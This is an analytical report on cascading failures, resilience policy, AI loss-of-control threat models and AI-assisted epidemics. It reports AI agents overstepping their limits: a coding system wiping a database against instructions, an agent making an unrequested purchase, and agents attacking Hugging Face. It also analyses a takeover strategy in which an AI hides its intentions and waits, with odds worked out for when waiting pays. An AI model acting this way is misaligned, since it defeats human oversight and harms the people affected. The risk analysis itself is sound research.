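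When NotPetya hit Maersk, staff needed more than two hours to disconnect the company's global network, and by then most of the damage was done. At 17 of its 76 port terminals, including some in the United States and India, the gates stopped working and lorries queued for miles. Maersk could not rebuild its network without the master list of users and their access rights, which was stored on about 150 servers. These servers constantly backed one another up over the same network, and NotPetya wiped all but one. The remaining server was in Ghana, where a local power cut had taken it offline before the attack. Employees flew its contents to Britain. The company then reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in about ten days, and handled much of its cargo by hand in the meantime. It estimated its losses at up to $300 million.

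NotPetya spread only through the networks it was already in, so within hours it had run out of machines to infect. Nobody contained it the way an operator isolates a grid. It was largely self-limiting in this report's sense, but it still did more damage than almost any earlier cyberattack. Its creators chose this limit. A program written to search the whole internet, like the WannaCry worm a month earlier, would not have stopped at the edge of a company's network.

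### The flash crash, 6 May 2010

The third cascade lasted about half an hour. The two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed it in a joint report that September. At 2:32 in the afternoon, when traders were already nervous, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in about twenty minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size by the same investor had taken more than five hours.

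High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the volume of trading, and because the program set its pace by volume, it sold even faster. The price fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes and then by another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds.

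At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds, under a rule that applied when the next orders in line would have moved the price too far. Five seconds was too short for anyone to analyse the situation, but it gave buyers time to place orders before anyone could sell again. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

Individual shares traded on other exchanges, which the pause did not cover, and the disorder continued there. Many firms' own systems had also paused to protect the firms from prices that looked wrong. With so many buyers gone, some shares of large companies sold for a cent and others for $100,000. By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The Dow Jones index closed down 348 points, after having been down nearly 1,000, and no major bank or trading firm failed.

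### Why some barriers held and others did not

In both the blackout and the crash, safeguards that protected their owners made things worse for everyone else. Spanish power plants disconnected to avoid damage, as designed, but each disconnection raised the voltage for neighbouring plants. A trading firm that stopped buying at 2:45 acted prudently but left the remaining sellers with fewer buyers. An automatic halt lowers R only if it stops what is spreading. The futures exchange's five-second pause did this because it stopped sellers as well as buyers. Many separate halts that each remove one participant can raise R instead.

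AI agents will pose the same design problem if companies give them authority to trade, order goods or switch equipment on and off. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), a paper for the RAND research organisation, Brian Jackson recommends rate limiters, which cap how many actions an agent can take in a given period. His example is an agent that mistakenly enters thousands of orders for a part instead of one. A cap of ten orders an hour would keep the mistake small enough for a clerk to correct. It would also let the agent's legitimate work continue, so it is less likely than a full stop to disrupt the people who depend on that work.

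Separation is the oldest barrier, and it worked best. The disconnecting lines confined the blackout to the peninsula. This was containment even though it was automatic, because engineers had installed the protection for such a case. But a line that can spread a failure can also bring help, and the French link helped restart the Spanish grid soon after the break. The Spanish and Portuguese governments have asked for more such links. Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, told Reuters that doubling the capacity would neither have prevented the blackout nor sped up the recovery, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*. His claim can be true even though the French link helped, because the first link lets a dark grid restart and a second one adds little.

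Separation can also work against software if a company acts quickly. Maersk took two hours, which was far too slow against a program that could wipe a bank's network in under a minute. Jackson wants data centres to be able to cut off one customer's misbehaving AI without shutting down the whole building. He writes that this is hard at present because one customer's activity is difficult to distinguish from the others'. An operator who must either do nothing or cut off hundreds of innocent customers will probably hesitate, and the delay could matter more than which option they choose.

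The value of spare capacity also depends on how quickly it can be used. Spain had enough idle reactors to make a difference, but people had to switch them on, and the decisive part of the cascade was over before anyone could have finished a phone call. For the same reason, manual operation did nothing to stop any of these three cascades, though it was useful afterwards. Maersk's staff moved containers using paper and private phones while the computers were down, and a utility that can work its switches by hand can restore supply without waiting for its software. Jackson accepts that maintaining such fallbacks alongside automated systems costs money. A manager would cut them first, since they produce nothing in an ordinary year.

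Diversity among systems works however fast a failure spreads, because no one has to act. NotPetya, for example, could infect only computers running Windows. But the systems have to differ in the property that the failure depends on. Spain's grid had a mix of solar, wind and conventional plants, but the renewable plants operated in the same way, without adjusting to changes in voltage, and some of the conventional plants that should have compensated did so too weakly.

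### The case for resilience

If barriers like these can usually confine a failure, governments could worry less about preventing every dangerous use of AI and spend more on the barriers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this shift in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through society at roughly the pace of earlier technologies such as electricity, and people to keep control of it.

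They argue that nobody can predict which uses of AI will do serious harm, and that estimates of the chance of catastrophe rest on neither comparable past events nor a precise model. Policies that depend on foreseeing the harm are therefore unreliable. Resilience requires much less foresight. They define it, following the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A hospital that can work for a week without its computers, for example, is safer whether a bad update, a criminal or a flood disables them.

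Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures into four groups. The first protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press. The second builds knowledge and capacity, for instance by hiring technical experts into government. The third consists of direct defences, including early warning systems, incident reporting and help for defenders who want to use AI. They believe that people with very different views of AI should be able to agree on these three. The fourth includes open release of AI models and competition among developers and regulators. These steps reduce dependence on any one supplier, but Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the same steps would make a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, harder to control if anyone built it.

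They also oppose the main alternative, letting only a few licensed organisations have powerful AI. They think this would be hard to enforce and would leave many products relying on the same few models, so one weakness could be exploited everywhere. They compare this risk to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The NotPetya malware, which also spread through Windows a decade later, supports the comparison.

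The three cascades partly support the case for resilience. In each, services or prices recovered within hours or weeks, and none of the affected countries came close to collapse. But in all three, the rest of the world was still functioning. Spain could draw on France, and Maersk could buy tens of thousands of computers because the factories and shops that sold them were open. The cascades are much weaker evidence about a failure that also disables those who would help. The same limitation applies to Jackson's reading of the AI incidents up to mid-2026, which is that the harm was fairly modest and fell largely on those who caused it.

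Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, discusses why governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. Jackson describes a related problem among firms, which scholars noticed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If the danger can arrive through a careless business partner, a company's own precautions protect it less, so it has less reason to pay for them.

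### Barriers that fail together

A more basic objection is that the barriers may not be independent. Suppose a city has four barriers that each fail one time in ten. If they are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 emergencies. Now suppose that all four need the phone network, which is down in 2 per cent of emergencies. Each barrier can still fail only one time in ten overall, so testing any one of them would give the same result as before. But all four now fail together in at least 2 per cent of emergencies, which is at least 200 times as often. A fifth barrier that needs the same network would hardly help, because it would also fail whenever the network is down.

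Maersk's 150 servers were a real case of this. Each server nominally had 149 spares, but they all shared one network, so the company had only a single barrier against losing them all. It was saved because an accident had taken one server off that network.

Sienicki and Sienicki list communications among the things that such barriers may share, and a communications failure also weakens the response to everything else. Without phones or data links, repair crews do not know where to go. Repairs take longer, and the phone network's backup batteries run down in the meantime, so more of the network fails. A society can keep all its engineers, spare parts and knowledge and still be unable to get them to the right place. The same physical damage then causes more further failures, which raises R. If a loss of communications raised R from 0.8 to 0.95, the total would go from 5 to 20, and if it raised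 R from 0.95 to 1.05, the total would have no limit.

Those numbers are only an illustration, and Sienicki and Sienicki provide none of their own. Their conceptual framework represents a society's ability to coordinate as a quantity that can shrink towards zero, but they say it is not a calibrated index. They also point out that feedback can dampen a disruption as well as strengthen it, and that local coordination may survive when national coordination does not. Maersk's employees, whose email and office phones had stopped working, organised much of the recovery over WhatsApp on their own mobiles. This would not have worked in Spain once the mobile masts' batteries had run out. The expert panel's recommendations on restoring the grid after a blackout include communication as well as the ability to restart power plants without power from the grid.

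Narayanan and Kapoor could accept nearly all of this. They want to eliminate single points of failure, and a phone network that every emergency plan relies on is one. The remedy is a radio system with its own power supply. A city's utilities and emergency services could find out whether it has such hidden dependencies by running a drill with the phones, the internet connection and the main AI supplier all switched off on the same day.

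## Whether a loss of control over AI would end by itself

A power surge can't look for another route when engineers disconnect a line, and NotPetya could only follow the instructions its makers had written. An AI system that had escaped human control might adapt, so the barriers that stopped those cascades might not stop it. There is an argument, though, that such a system could not do its worst for long, because it would be destroying the things that keep it running. It has four steps:

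1. An AI system needs data centres, networks, electricity and factories, and people to run and repair them.
2. A societal collapse would stop all of these from working.
3. An AI system that caused a collapse would therefore disable itself.
4. Once the system had stopped, the harm would stop growing.

If every step of the argument holds, a loss of control that leads to collapse would end by itself. This has never been tested with a real AI system, so the evidence consists of conceptual papers, invented scenarios and a few small incidents.

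The argument is strongest for accidental loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates accidental loss of control, which results from interactions among many systems or from overdependence on them, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system intentionally works against people. In one of his accidental cases, AI agents compete for electricity or money so fast that they exhaust the supply before anyone can intervene. The shortage would affect the agents as well as people. He expects accidental dynamics to stop once something breaks the links between the systems.

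### What an AI system would need to keep running

Gruetzemacher lists five "survival dependencies" of an advanced AI system: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and the generation and distribution of power. He argues that a system would need all five to function worldwide, but that some of them would be enough by themselves for it to survive in one place or region. The second claim makes more sense if it means a small set of them, such as a data centre with its own power plant, because a data centre can't run without electricity.

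Losing some of these dependencies would also stop an AI system much sooner than losing others. A computer stops as soon as its power and its backup fail, but a shortage of new computers takes years to matter. If 5 per cent of a data centre's working machines broke down each year and nobody replaced them, 60 per cent would still be working after ten years, provided that the power and cooling lasted. A society can collapse much faster than that. The first step of the argument is therefore correct that an AI system could not run forever without factories, but the system could still run long enough to do a lot of harm.

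Gruetzemacher's list does not include people, who currently build, repair and guard everything on it. Robots would have to take over that work before an AI system could do without people. No robots yet run a chip factory or a national grid without human staff, which is the best reason to think that a system that destroyed society today would not last. That reason weakens as people hand over more repair work to machines.

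*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes the conventional scenario, which contradicts the self-limiting argument. In this scenario, a superintelligent AI would have no natural check like the shortage of prey that limits the number of predators. Each computer it acquired would make it better at acquiring the next and leave people less able to intervene. The scenario also gives the AI access to the world's factories and power grids from the start. Without that access, its computers would wear out and it could not make new ones, so it would face a check much like the predators'.

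### How much a collapse would switch off

A society can suffer enormous harm even when most of its electricity demand is met. Stix and colleagues estimated the cost of a scenario in which AI systems that manage energy use cause longer and longer blackouts, take control of power plants and block human intervention. They assumed that 5 to 15 per cent of electricity demand in the European Union and the United States would go unmet for three months.

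At the low end, customers would go without about 82 million megawatt-hours. At $10,000 each, the cost is $0.82 trillion, which the appendix misprints as billion. At the high end, 246 million megawatt-hours at $15,000 each come to $3.69 trillion. The central estimate is the midpoint, $2.26 trillion. The price per megawatt-hour comes from a study of the Texas grid and applies to outages of 8 to 16 hours, so it is a weak basis for estimating the cost of a three-month shortage. People might adapt and lose less per megawatt-hour, or lose far more once food ran out and water pumps stopped.

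Whatever the true cost, utilities in this scenario still meet at least 85 per cent of demand. That would be more than enough for the data centres if they kept their supply, and a government might give them priority if hospitals and water companies relied on the AI that ran there. The second step of the argument therefore assumes a more complete collapse than would necessarily occur. A collapse in one region would also leave computers in other regions untouched.

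The harm in this scenario also doesn't end by itself. Countries remove AI from their critical infrastructure, and public services get worse as a result. Another scenario that Stix and colleagues priced ends similarly. A security system used across American government, banking and health care locks out its own administrators, and hospitals and ports slow drastically until staff take the systems offline. They estimate the cost at $13.3 trillion, the midpoint between the costs of Hurricane Sandy and Hurricane Maria, each scaled up to the whole country. Since the Maria figure is about twenty times the Sandy figure, the midpoint is little better than a guess.

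### When the system stops and the harm goes on

Stix and colleagues divide persistence, or how hard it is to interrupt harm, into the difficulty of preventing the AI system from doing anything further and the difficulty of interrupting what it has already started. The fourth step of the self-limiting argument overlooks the second difficulty. In one example from Stix and colleagues, an AI system escalates a military conflict until both sides are bombing each other, and switching off the system would not end the war.

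The three degrees of loss of control introduced earlier depend on both persistence and severity. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of damage, the inflation-adjusted value of the highest economic threshold the US government used in 2011 to define a national-level event. Strict loss of control affects all of humanity, even if it begins in a single country.

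To define these degrees, the researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Eight of the 12 were bounded, and the four strict ones all ended in human extinction. These numbers reflect what people have chosen to write about, so they don't show that two thirds of real cases would be containable. The researchers' graph also uses economic damage to measure both severity and persistence, so it can't distinguish a disaster that ends in a week from an equally costly one that lasts for years. That difference is what matters for whether harm ends by itself.

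They left human disempowerment out of their scope because it is so uncertain, although Gruetzemacher counts it among the possible results of an irreversible loss of control.

A collapse would only pause the loss of control if the AI system survived in some inactive form, because stored software can run again once people restore the computers. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting emergency restrictions before removing the threat would bring back the conditions that existed before the restrictions. Restoring power after a collapse would have the same effect if the threat remained.

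### Whether a capable system would wait

An AI system that could work out that it depends on society would have a reason not to wreck society until it could manage on its own. The argument that a loss of control would end by itself would then apply mainly to systems too limited to foresee the consequences, which are less worrying.

The same logic applies to any attempt to seize control. A small, visible attempt would alert people, who could shut the system down and strengthen their defences against another attempt. A capable adversary would do better to behave well until it expected to succeed everywhere at once. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues that Stix and colleagues quote, the AI system waits until 2030 and then strikes many major cities at the same time. If this argument is right, years of good behaviour are weak evidence of safety, because a patient adversary would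 behave the same way as a harmless system during that time.

Waiting is risky for the system too, because developers keep replacing their models. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of success today and would have a 60 per cent chance in two years. If it has a 50 per cent chance of still being in use by then, waiting gives it a 30 per cent chance of success, so it does better to wait. If its chance of lasting that long is only 10 per cent, waiting gives it a 6 per cent chance, so it does better to act now. Gruetzemacher likewise writes that systems which expect to be replaced soon may take significant risks.

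The waiting strategy is also hard to carry out, because the system would have to pursue a goal for years, judge its own chances correctly and conceal its intentions the whole time. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives reasons to doubt that AI would take over at all. Future systems may be less power-seeking and less capable than the standard arguments assume. People might also avoid building systems that would try to take over, or use their own AI tools to resist them.

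Systems that fell short of these demands would probably act early, and people would notice. People have already noticed minor failures. Stix and colleagues describe a coding system that wiped a company's database despite instructions to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Neither system was trying to seize power. On a larger scale, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company disclosed the attack within days, according to OpenAI's technical report.

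Competition between AI systems would make early attempts more likely, since a system that waited could lose its opportunity to a rival. If ten systems each had a 20 per cent chance of acting prematurely in a given year, and their decisions were independent, the chance of at least one doing so would be 89 per cent. But Kim and colleagues found correlated errors across companies, which suggests that the decisions might not be independent. If all ten always made the same choice, the chance would be only 20 per cent, but any premature attempt would involve all ten.

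Both sides could be right about different systems. Early, clumsy attempts by AI to escape human control would give people practice and a motive to prepare, but they would come from less capable systems and reveal little about the intentions of a more capable one.

Gruetzemacher suggests that preparation could itself deter an adversary. A system planning to take over infrastructure would be less certain of success if that were harder to do. In the example above, preparation lowers the 60 per cent chance of success later. That might push a system to make its attempt now, when its chance is 10 per cent, or less if the defences are already in place. A failed early attempt could still do great damage, but it is better for people than a well-prepared attempt later.

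### Whether it could reach everyone

Distance protects people even from a well-timed attack by an AI system. RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined ways AI might kill everyone. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the researchers found extinction possible but extremely difficult to bring about. They judged nuclear war and climate change unlikely routes to extinction and pandemics a bigger threat. Michael Vermeer, who worked on the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war are more tangible concerns to him than AI doom.

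Scattered survivors would be difficult to kill. A disaster that killed 99.9 per cent of eight billion people would still leave eight million alive, and the society that maintained the AI system's power supply and computers would be gone long before the last of them died.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI system would not need to reach everyone quickly. If people had permanently lost control of it, it would have billions of years to act. It could also turn some people against others, as rulers with simple technology have done in past genocides.

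This is a fair objection to any argument that considers only sudden disasters. But it depends on the AI system being able to keep itself running indefinitely, and the self-limiting argument is that it couldn't. A system that killed people quickly would face the problem of distance, while a slower one would need either its own robots and factories or a human society that kept serving it. Extinction becomes much more plausible if AI can maintain itself without people, so monitoring that ability would be more useful than monitoring the destructive power of any particular weapon.

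### Losing control without a collapse

The loss of control described so far is a sudden event, but it could also be a slow process with no major breakdown for years. Kasirzadeh contrasts the sudden scenario with her "accumulative hypothesis", in which AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments facing crises at home can't organise a common response.

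Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without any permanent loss for humanity. She answers that the world is now far more interconnected, citing how COVID-19 began in one region and affected the whole world's economy. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can reach everyone, but poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because it did not cause a global collapse.

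Bales explains in more detail how separate harms might add up to what he calls a polycrisis. His central idea is that some harms reduce society's ability to deal with the others. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people can pay to avoid many of the problems, so they have less reason to fix them. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong.

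This is a looser form of the R in the earlier sections, and nobody has measured whether it is above or below 1. Bales accepts that some interactions would help, such as a dramatic accident that leads to careful regulation, but he sets them aside to examine how things could go badly wrong.

One of his routes to catastrophe requires no adversary. AI becomes better, cheaper or faster than people at more and more tasks, and groups that refuse to delegate to it lose out to groups that do. Eventually the most powerful groups have handed over most of their decisions to AI. Their systems compete on behalf of their owners' narrow interests and pursue easily measured targets, such as economic output, even where those targets conflict with people's wellbeing.

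Bales cites Kulveit and others (2025) for the view that a society with fewer human decision-makers would become less responsive to human preferences. Gruetzemacher cites the same work on "gradual disempowerment" when he describes people who have depended on AI for so long that they have lost essential skills or can't agree to switch it off. He calls the institutional version, which takes years, "slow capture".

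The self-limiting argument does not apply to this outcome, because the power stations keep running, perhaps better than before, and the AI systems have everything they need. Collapse is instead a risk of trying to regain control. One of the scenarios whose cost Stix and colleagues estimated comes from Critch and Russell. In it, people have to decide when to shut down a network of automated production. In the best case they succeed, but then endure decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. Stix and colleagues put the cost at $16.7 trillion, based on the 15 per cent fall in world output during the first three years of the Great Depression. They call this figure extremely conservative because the disruption would last for decades.

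Gradually growing dependence on AI could also make a deliberate takeover easier. Bales points out that a system that already made most of the important decisions would need less ability to seize the rest and would take less risk in trying. A divided and confused society would also be slower to recognise the attempt. A patient AI adversary might only need to stay useful while people delegated more to it.

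### Whether one country could opt out

This kind of dependence can spread between countries that share no software or power lines. If shipping companies in one country cut their costs by a tenth by letting AI plan every route, their foreign competitors have to follow or lose customers. Armies face the same pressure if a rival's AI makes decisions faster than their officers can. No system fails in the process, so nothing sets off an alarm. Stix and colleagues warn that in a creeping loss of control, it may be hard to say when control was lost.

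Bales thinks any group that gave up AI while others kept it might lose out to them. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the world splits into an American-led and a Chinese-centred bloc with separate technology and finance, and small countries must join one or risk economic isolation. A small country that opted out of AI would therefore lose trade as well.

A rich country may be able to bear the economic cost of going without AI. If its economy grew by 2 per cent a year without AI while otherwise similar countries grew by 4 per cent with it, after twenty years its output would be about a third below theirs but nearly 50 per cent above today's. Its citizens might accept that, but they would be less likely to accept a much weaker army. They would also remain exposed to their neighbours' mistakes through trade.

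Partly opting out looks more practical. Water companies, local power networks and courts mostly have no foreign competitors, so they would lose little by keeping enough trained people to work without AI. Exporters could still use as much AI as their rivals. The country would depend on AI for much of its income, but it could switch the systems off without losing its water supply.

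## How far an epidemic started with AI help would spread

An AI system that wrecked society might lose the power stations and data centres it runs on, but an epidemic started with AI help would keep spreading without them, because it passes from person to person. By helping somebody make or alter a pathogen, AI could affect whether an epidemic starts and perhaps how dangerous the pathogen is. After that, how far the epidemic spreads would depend on biology, travel and how people respond, as in a natural epidemic. Past pandemics are therefore good evidence about the spread, but there is little evidence about AI's part.

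Epidemiologists use R much as the earlier sections did. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* defines the basic reproduction number, R₀, as the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. R falls below R₀ as people become immune or avoid each other. If R stays at 2 and each round of infection takes five days, one case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth round, after 100 days. Such a virus would spread more slowly than CrowdStrike's faulty file, which disabled millions of computers in 78 minutes, but nobody could withdraw it as CrowdStrike withdrew the file.

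An epidemic eventually runs short of people to infect, but far too late to keep it local. In the simplest models, when each case initially infects two others on average (R = 2), new infections start to fall only once half the population is immune, and about 80 per cent of people have caught the disease by the end.

### One introduction and many

Many infected travellers start no outbreak at all. In a simple model, each infected person passes on the disease at a steady rate until they recover, which happens at a random moment. The next event is either a new infection, with probability R/(R + 1), or recovery, with probability 1/(R + 1). If recovery comes first, the chain is over. If an infection comes first, there are two infectious people, and both of their chains have to die out. Writing q for the chance that a chain dies out gives:

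q = 1/(R + 1) + q² × R/(R + 1)

When R is above 1, the solution is q = 1/R, so at R = 2 half of all introductions die out. A country that receives one infected traveller has an even chance of escaping an epidemic, but if it receives five, the chance that all five chains die out is ½ to the fifth power, or about 3 per cent. Distance reduces the number of infected visitors, but it doesn't help much once an epidemic abroad is so large that they keep arriving.

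The result depends on how evenly people spread the disease. The Poisson assumption used earlier for failing systems has less variation than this model, so fewer chains die out under it. Real diseases can have much more variation than this model. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* compared imported and local cases in many countries early in the pandemic and estimated that about 10 per cent of infected people may have caused 80 per cent of further infections. That estimate is uncertain, and a review cited in *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies* found values from 1 to 38 per cent across studies.

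Here is what the three assumptions imply at the same R of 2:

| How evenly people spread the disease | One introduction dies out | Five all die out | Thirty all die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly evenly (Poisson) | 20% | 0.03% | practically never |
| Simple model (1/R) | 50% | 3% | practically never |
| Very unevenly (about a tenth of people cause 80% of infections) | 89% | 56% | 3% |

With very uneven spread, a country could receive five infected visitors and still have a better than even chance of avoiding an outbreak. Its government might credit its own policies when it had been lucky. Thirty visitors would create the same risk as five do in the simple model. In a simulation of a university, *Temporal dynamics of viral load and false negative rate* found that superspreaders, the few people who infect many others, made outbreaks less likely, but the outbreaks that did happen caused as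 much illness as they would have without superspreaders.

Cutting travel mostly delays an epidemic's spread to other countries. If cases abroad double every five days, stopping 90 per cent of travellers delays the arrival of a given number of infected people by about 17 days, and stopping 99 per cent delays it by about 33. A country is much safer if it uses the delay to bring its own R, the average number of people each case infects, below 1, because every outbreak started by a traveller then dies out.

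### Why flights matter more than miles

The physicists Dirk Brockmann and Dirk Helbing showed in 2013 that air-travel links predict when an epidemic will reach a place better than distance on a map does. They used an "effective distance" based on where travellers go. A direct link between two places has length 1 − ln(P), where P is the share of travellers leaving the first place who go to the second. The effective distance is the total length of the links along the shortest route.

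Suppose 1 per cent of travellers leaving a city go to a nearby town, and 20 per cent go to a large airport on another continent. The town is then 5.6 units from the city, and the airport is 2.6 units from it. If 20 per cent of the travellers leaving that airport go on to another city, that city is 5.2 units from the first. The epidemic will probably reach the second city before the nearby town, even though the second city is two long flights away.

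*Saving Human Lives* (2014) explains that a global epidemic looks like a regular wave spreading outwards when it is mapped by effective distance, although it seems to jump about at random on an ordinary map. Anyone who knows the wave's speed can work out when it will reach each airport. The pattern also helps investigators find where an outbreak began, which could matter a great deal if someone had caused it deliberately.

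An earlier model, in *Global disease spread* (2008), used only passenger flows and city populations, and it predicted very accurately the order in which simulated epidemics reached different cities. *Effective Distances for Epidemics Spreading on Complex Networks* (2016) later included all possible routes, whereas Brockmann and Helbing had used only the most probable one. Its distances closely matched arrival times in simulations on the American airport network. Simulations are a fairly easy test, because the modeller decides how people travel. Brockmann and Helbing also used data from SARS in 2003 and the influenza pandemic of 2009, which is better evidence. But effective distance predicts when infected people arrive, and a country that receives them may still prevent an outbreak.

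### Why SARS stopped and COVID-19 did not

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) and COVID-19 are coronavirus diseases that first appeared in China and spread to several continents through air travel. The World Health Organization counted about 8,100 SARS cases and fewer than 800 deaths before the outbreak ended in July 2003. Governments have reported more than 770 million COVID-19 cases and about seven million deaths, and the true figures are higher.

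Health workers contained SARS by isolating patients and by tracing and quarantining their contacts. *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19* describes an influential analysis by Fraser and others of why this worked. They identified three things that decide whether such measures can control an outbreak: R₀, the time between one infection and the next, and the share of transmission that happens before symptoms or without them.

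The last of these mattered most. *Avian Influenza* attributes the quick containment of SARS mainly to patients not being contagious before they had recognisable symptoms. A doctor who isolated someone with a fever was usually in time. People with COVID-19, however, could infect others while they still felt well. In one small Korean cluster described in *Outbreak investigation*, the infected people had 140 contacts before their symptoms began and 52 afterwards.

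Whether isolating patients stops an outbreak depends on how much transmission happens before symptoms appear. Suppose R is 3 and health workers isolate every patient as soon as symptoms start. If 10 per cent of transmission happens before then, R falls to 0.3 and the outbreak ends. If 40 per cent does, R is still 1.2 and the outbreak keeps growing. Real isolation is slower and misses people, so an outbreak can keep growing with less transmission before symptoms than this example implies. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* reports a model of COVID-19 in which, with R₀ above 2.5, tracing and isolation succeeded when less than 1 per cent of transmission came before symptoms.

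Timing also affects how much airport screening helps. In two of the models in the same review, screening caught 34 to 54 per cent of infected travellers. If an epidemic doubles every five days, catching half of them delays it by only five days. In another model, screening combined with advice to travellers could delay a local outbreak by 83 days or more, but only while fewer than one infected traveller a week was arriving.

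Governments also responded late to COVID-19. When WHO called it a pandemic on 11 March 2020, 114 countries had already reported cases. The European Union closed its external borders on 17 March. *Human security as biosecurity* calls the border closures of that spring "likely too little, too late". A faster response would have saved many lives, but it might not have stopped the virus everywhere, because so much of the spread went undetected.

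Nobody could predict the course of an AI-assisted epidemic in its first weeks, because nobody would know yet whether it was more like SARS or COVID-19.

### What islands gained by closing

The sea alone does little to protect islands from an epidemic. *Modeling the Impact of Pandemic Influenza on Pacific Islands* (Wilson, Mansoor and colleagues, 2005) reports that the 1918 influenza pandemic killed about 5 per cent of the population of Fiji, 10 per cent in Tahiti and 19 to 22 per cent in Western Samoa. A ship from New Zealand had brought the disease to Western Samoa. Neighbouring American Samoa, where the governor quarantined arriving ships, had no influenza deaths.

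New Zealand is the best-known example of a country that delayed the spread of COVID-19 by closing its border. In March 2020 it shut out almost everyone except citizens and residents, and soon required those who returned to spend two weeks in quarantine. A strict lockdown ended the spread inside the country, which then went about 100 days in the middle of the year without finding a case outside quarantine. There were later outbreaks, but only about 50 people had died of COVID-19 by the end of 2021. The closure let most people get vaccinated before they were exposed to the virus, and the government reopened the border in stages during 2022.

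New Zealand's border closure did considerable harm. Output fell by more than a tenth in the quarter of the first lockdown, although the lockdown itself accounts for much of that, and foreign tourism almost stopped for two years. Citizens abroad had to compete for too few quarantine places, and in 2022 the High Court found that the lottery for these places had unjustifiably infringed some citizens' right to come home.

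Other islands also did well. The Maldives and Trinidad and Tobago contained the virus for the first three months even though both depend on tourism, according to *Early COVID-19 response in two small island developing states*. *No Place to Hide?* reports that islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people across the whole pandemic, compared with 194.3 in other countries, even though islands generally scored worse on health security.

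The comparison can't separate the effect of closing borders from other differences, such as the age of the population. Britain is an island too, but it left its borders largely open in early 2020 and had one of the highest death rates in western Europe that spring. Still, the gap is large enough to count against a claim, quoted in *Human security as biosecurity*, that COVID-19 disproved the idea that "any country can be an island in an integrated global economy". Several countries kept the virus out for a long time while goods kept arriving, though the claim may be true of trade.

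Whether closing the border is justified depends mainly on how deadly the disease is. *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* weighed the value of the lives saved against the economic losses and found that, under some plausible conditions, an island would benefit from closing its border in a very severe pandemic. The disease has to be worse to justify a longer closure or one that also interrupts imports and exports. The calculation assumes that closure has some chance of working. The government would also have to decide before it knew how deadly the disease was.

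The New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson have studied islands as refuges in a more extreme case, a pandemic that threatens human survival. They scored island nations on features such as population, location and resources to find which could best shut themselves off and later help rebuild the world. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland. Such a refuge would not protect other countries, but it would make extinction much less likely, so it is relevant to Q, the chance that humanity avoids a permanent loss after a catastrophe.

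The ranking shows which islands have suitable features, but not whether they could manage for years without imported fuel, medicines and machine parts. *No Place to Hide?* notes that societies dependent on imported food and energy are probably more vulnerable in a pandemic, while subsistence farmers and small remote communities may cope better. New Zealand's success in 2020 also came under easier conditions, since other countries were still making the goods it needed.

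### How much AI would help someone start one

Nobody is known to have started an epidemic with AI's help. The main evidence about whether AI could help comes from experiments and from tests that AI companies run on their own models.

AI models score very well on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that one OpenAI model from early 2025 beat 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks with AI models as with the internet alone. Laboratory work also requires manual skill, so neither result shows that a novice could do it.

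In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in biology. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best AI models of mid-2025, with the models' biological safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the main set of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant.

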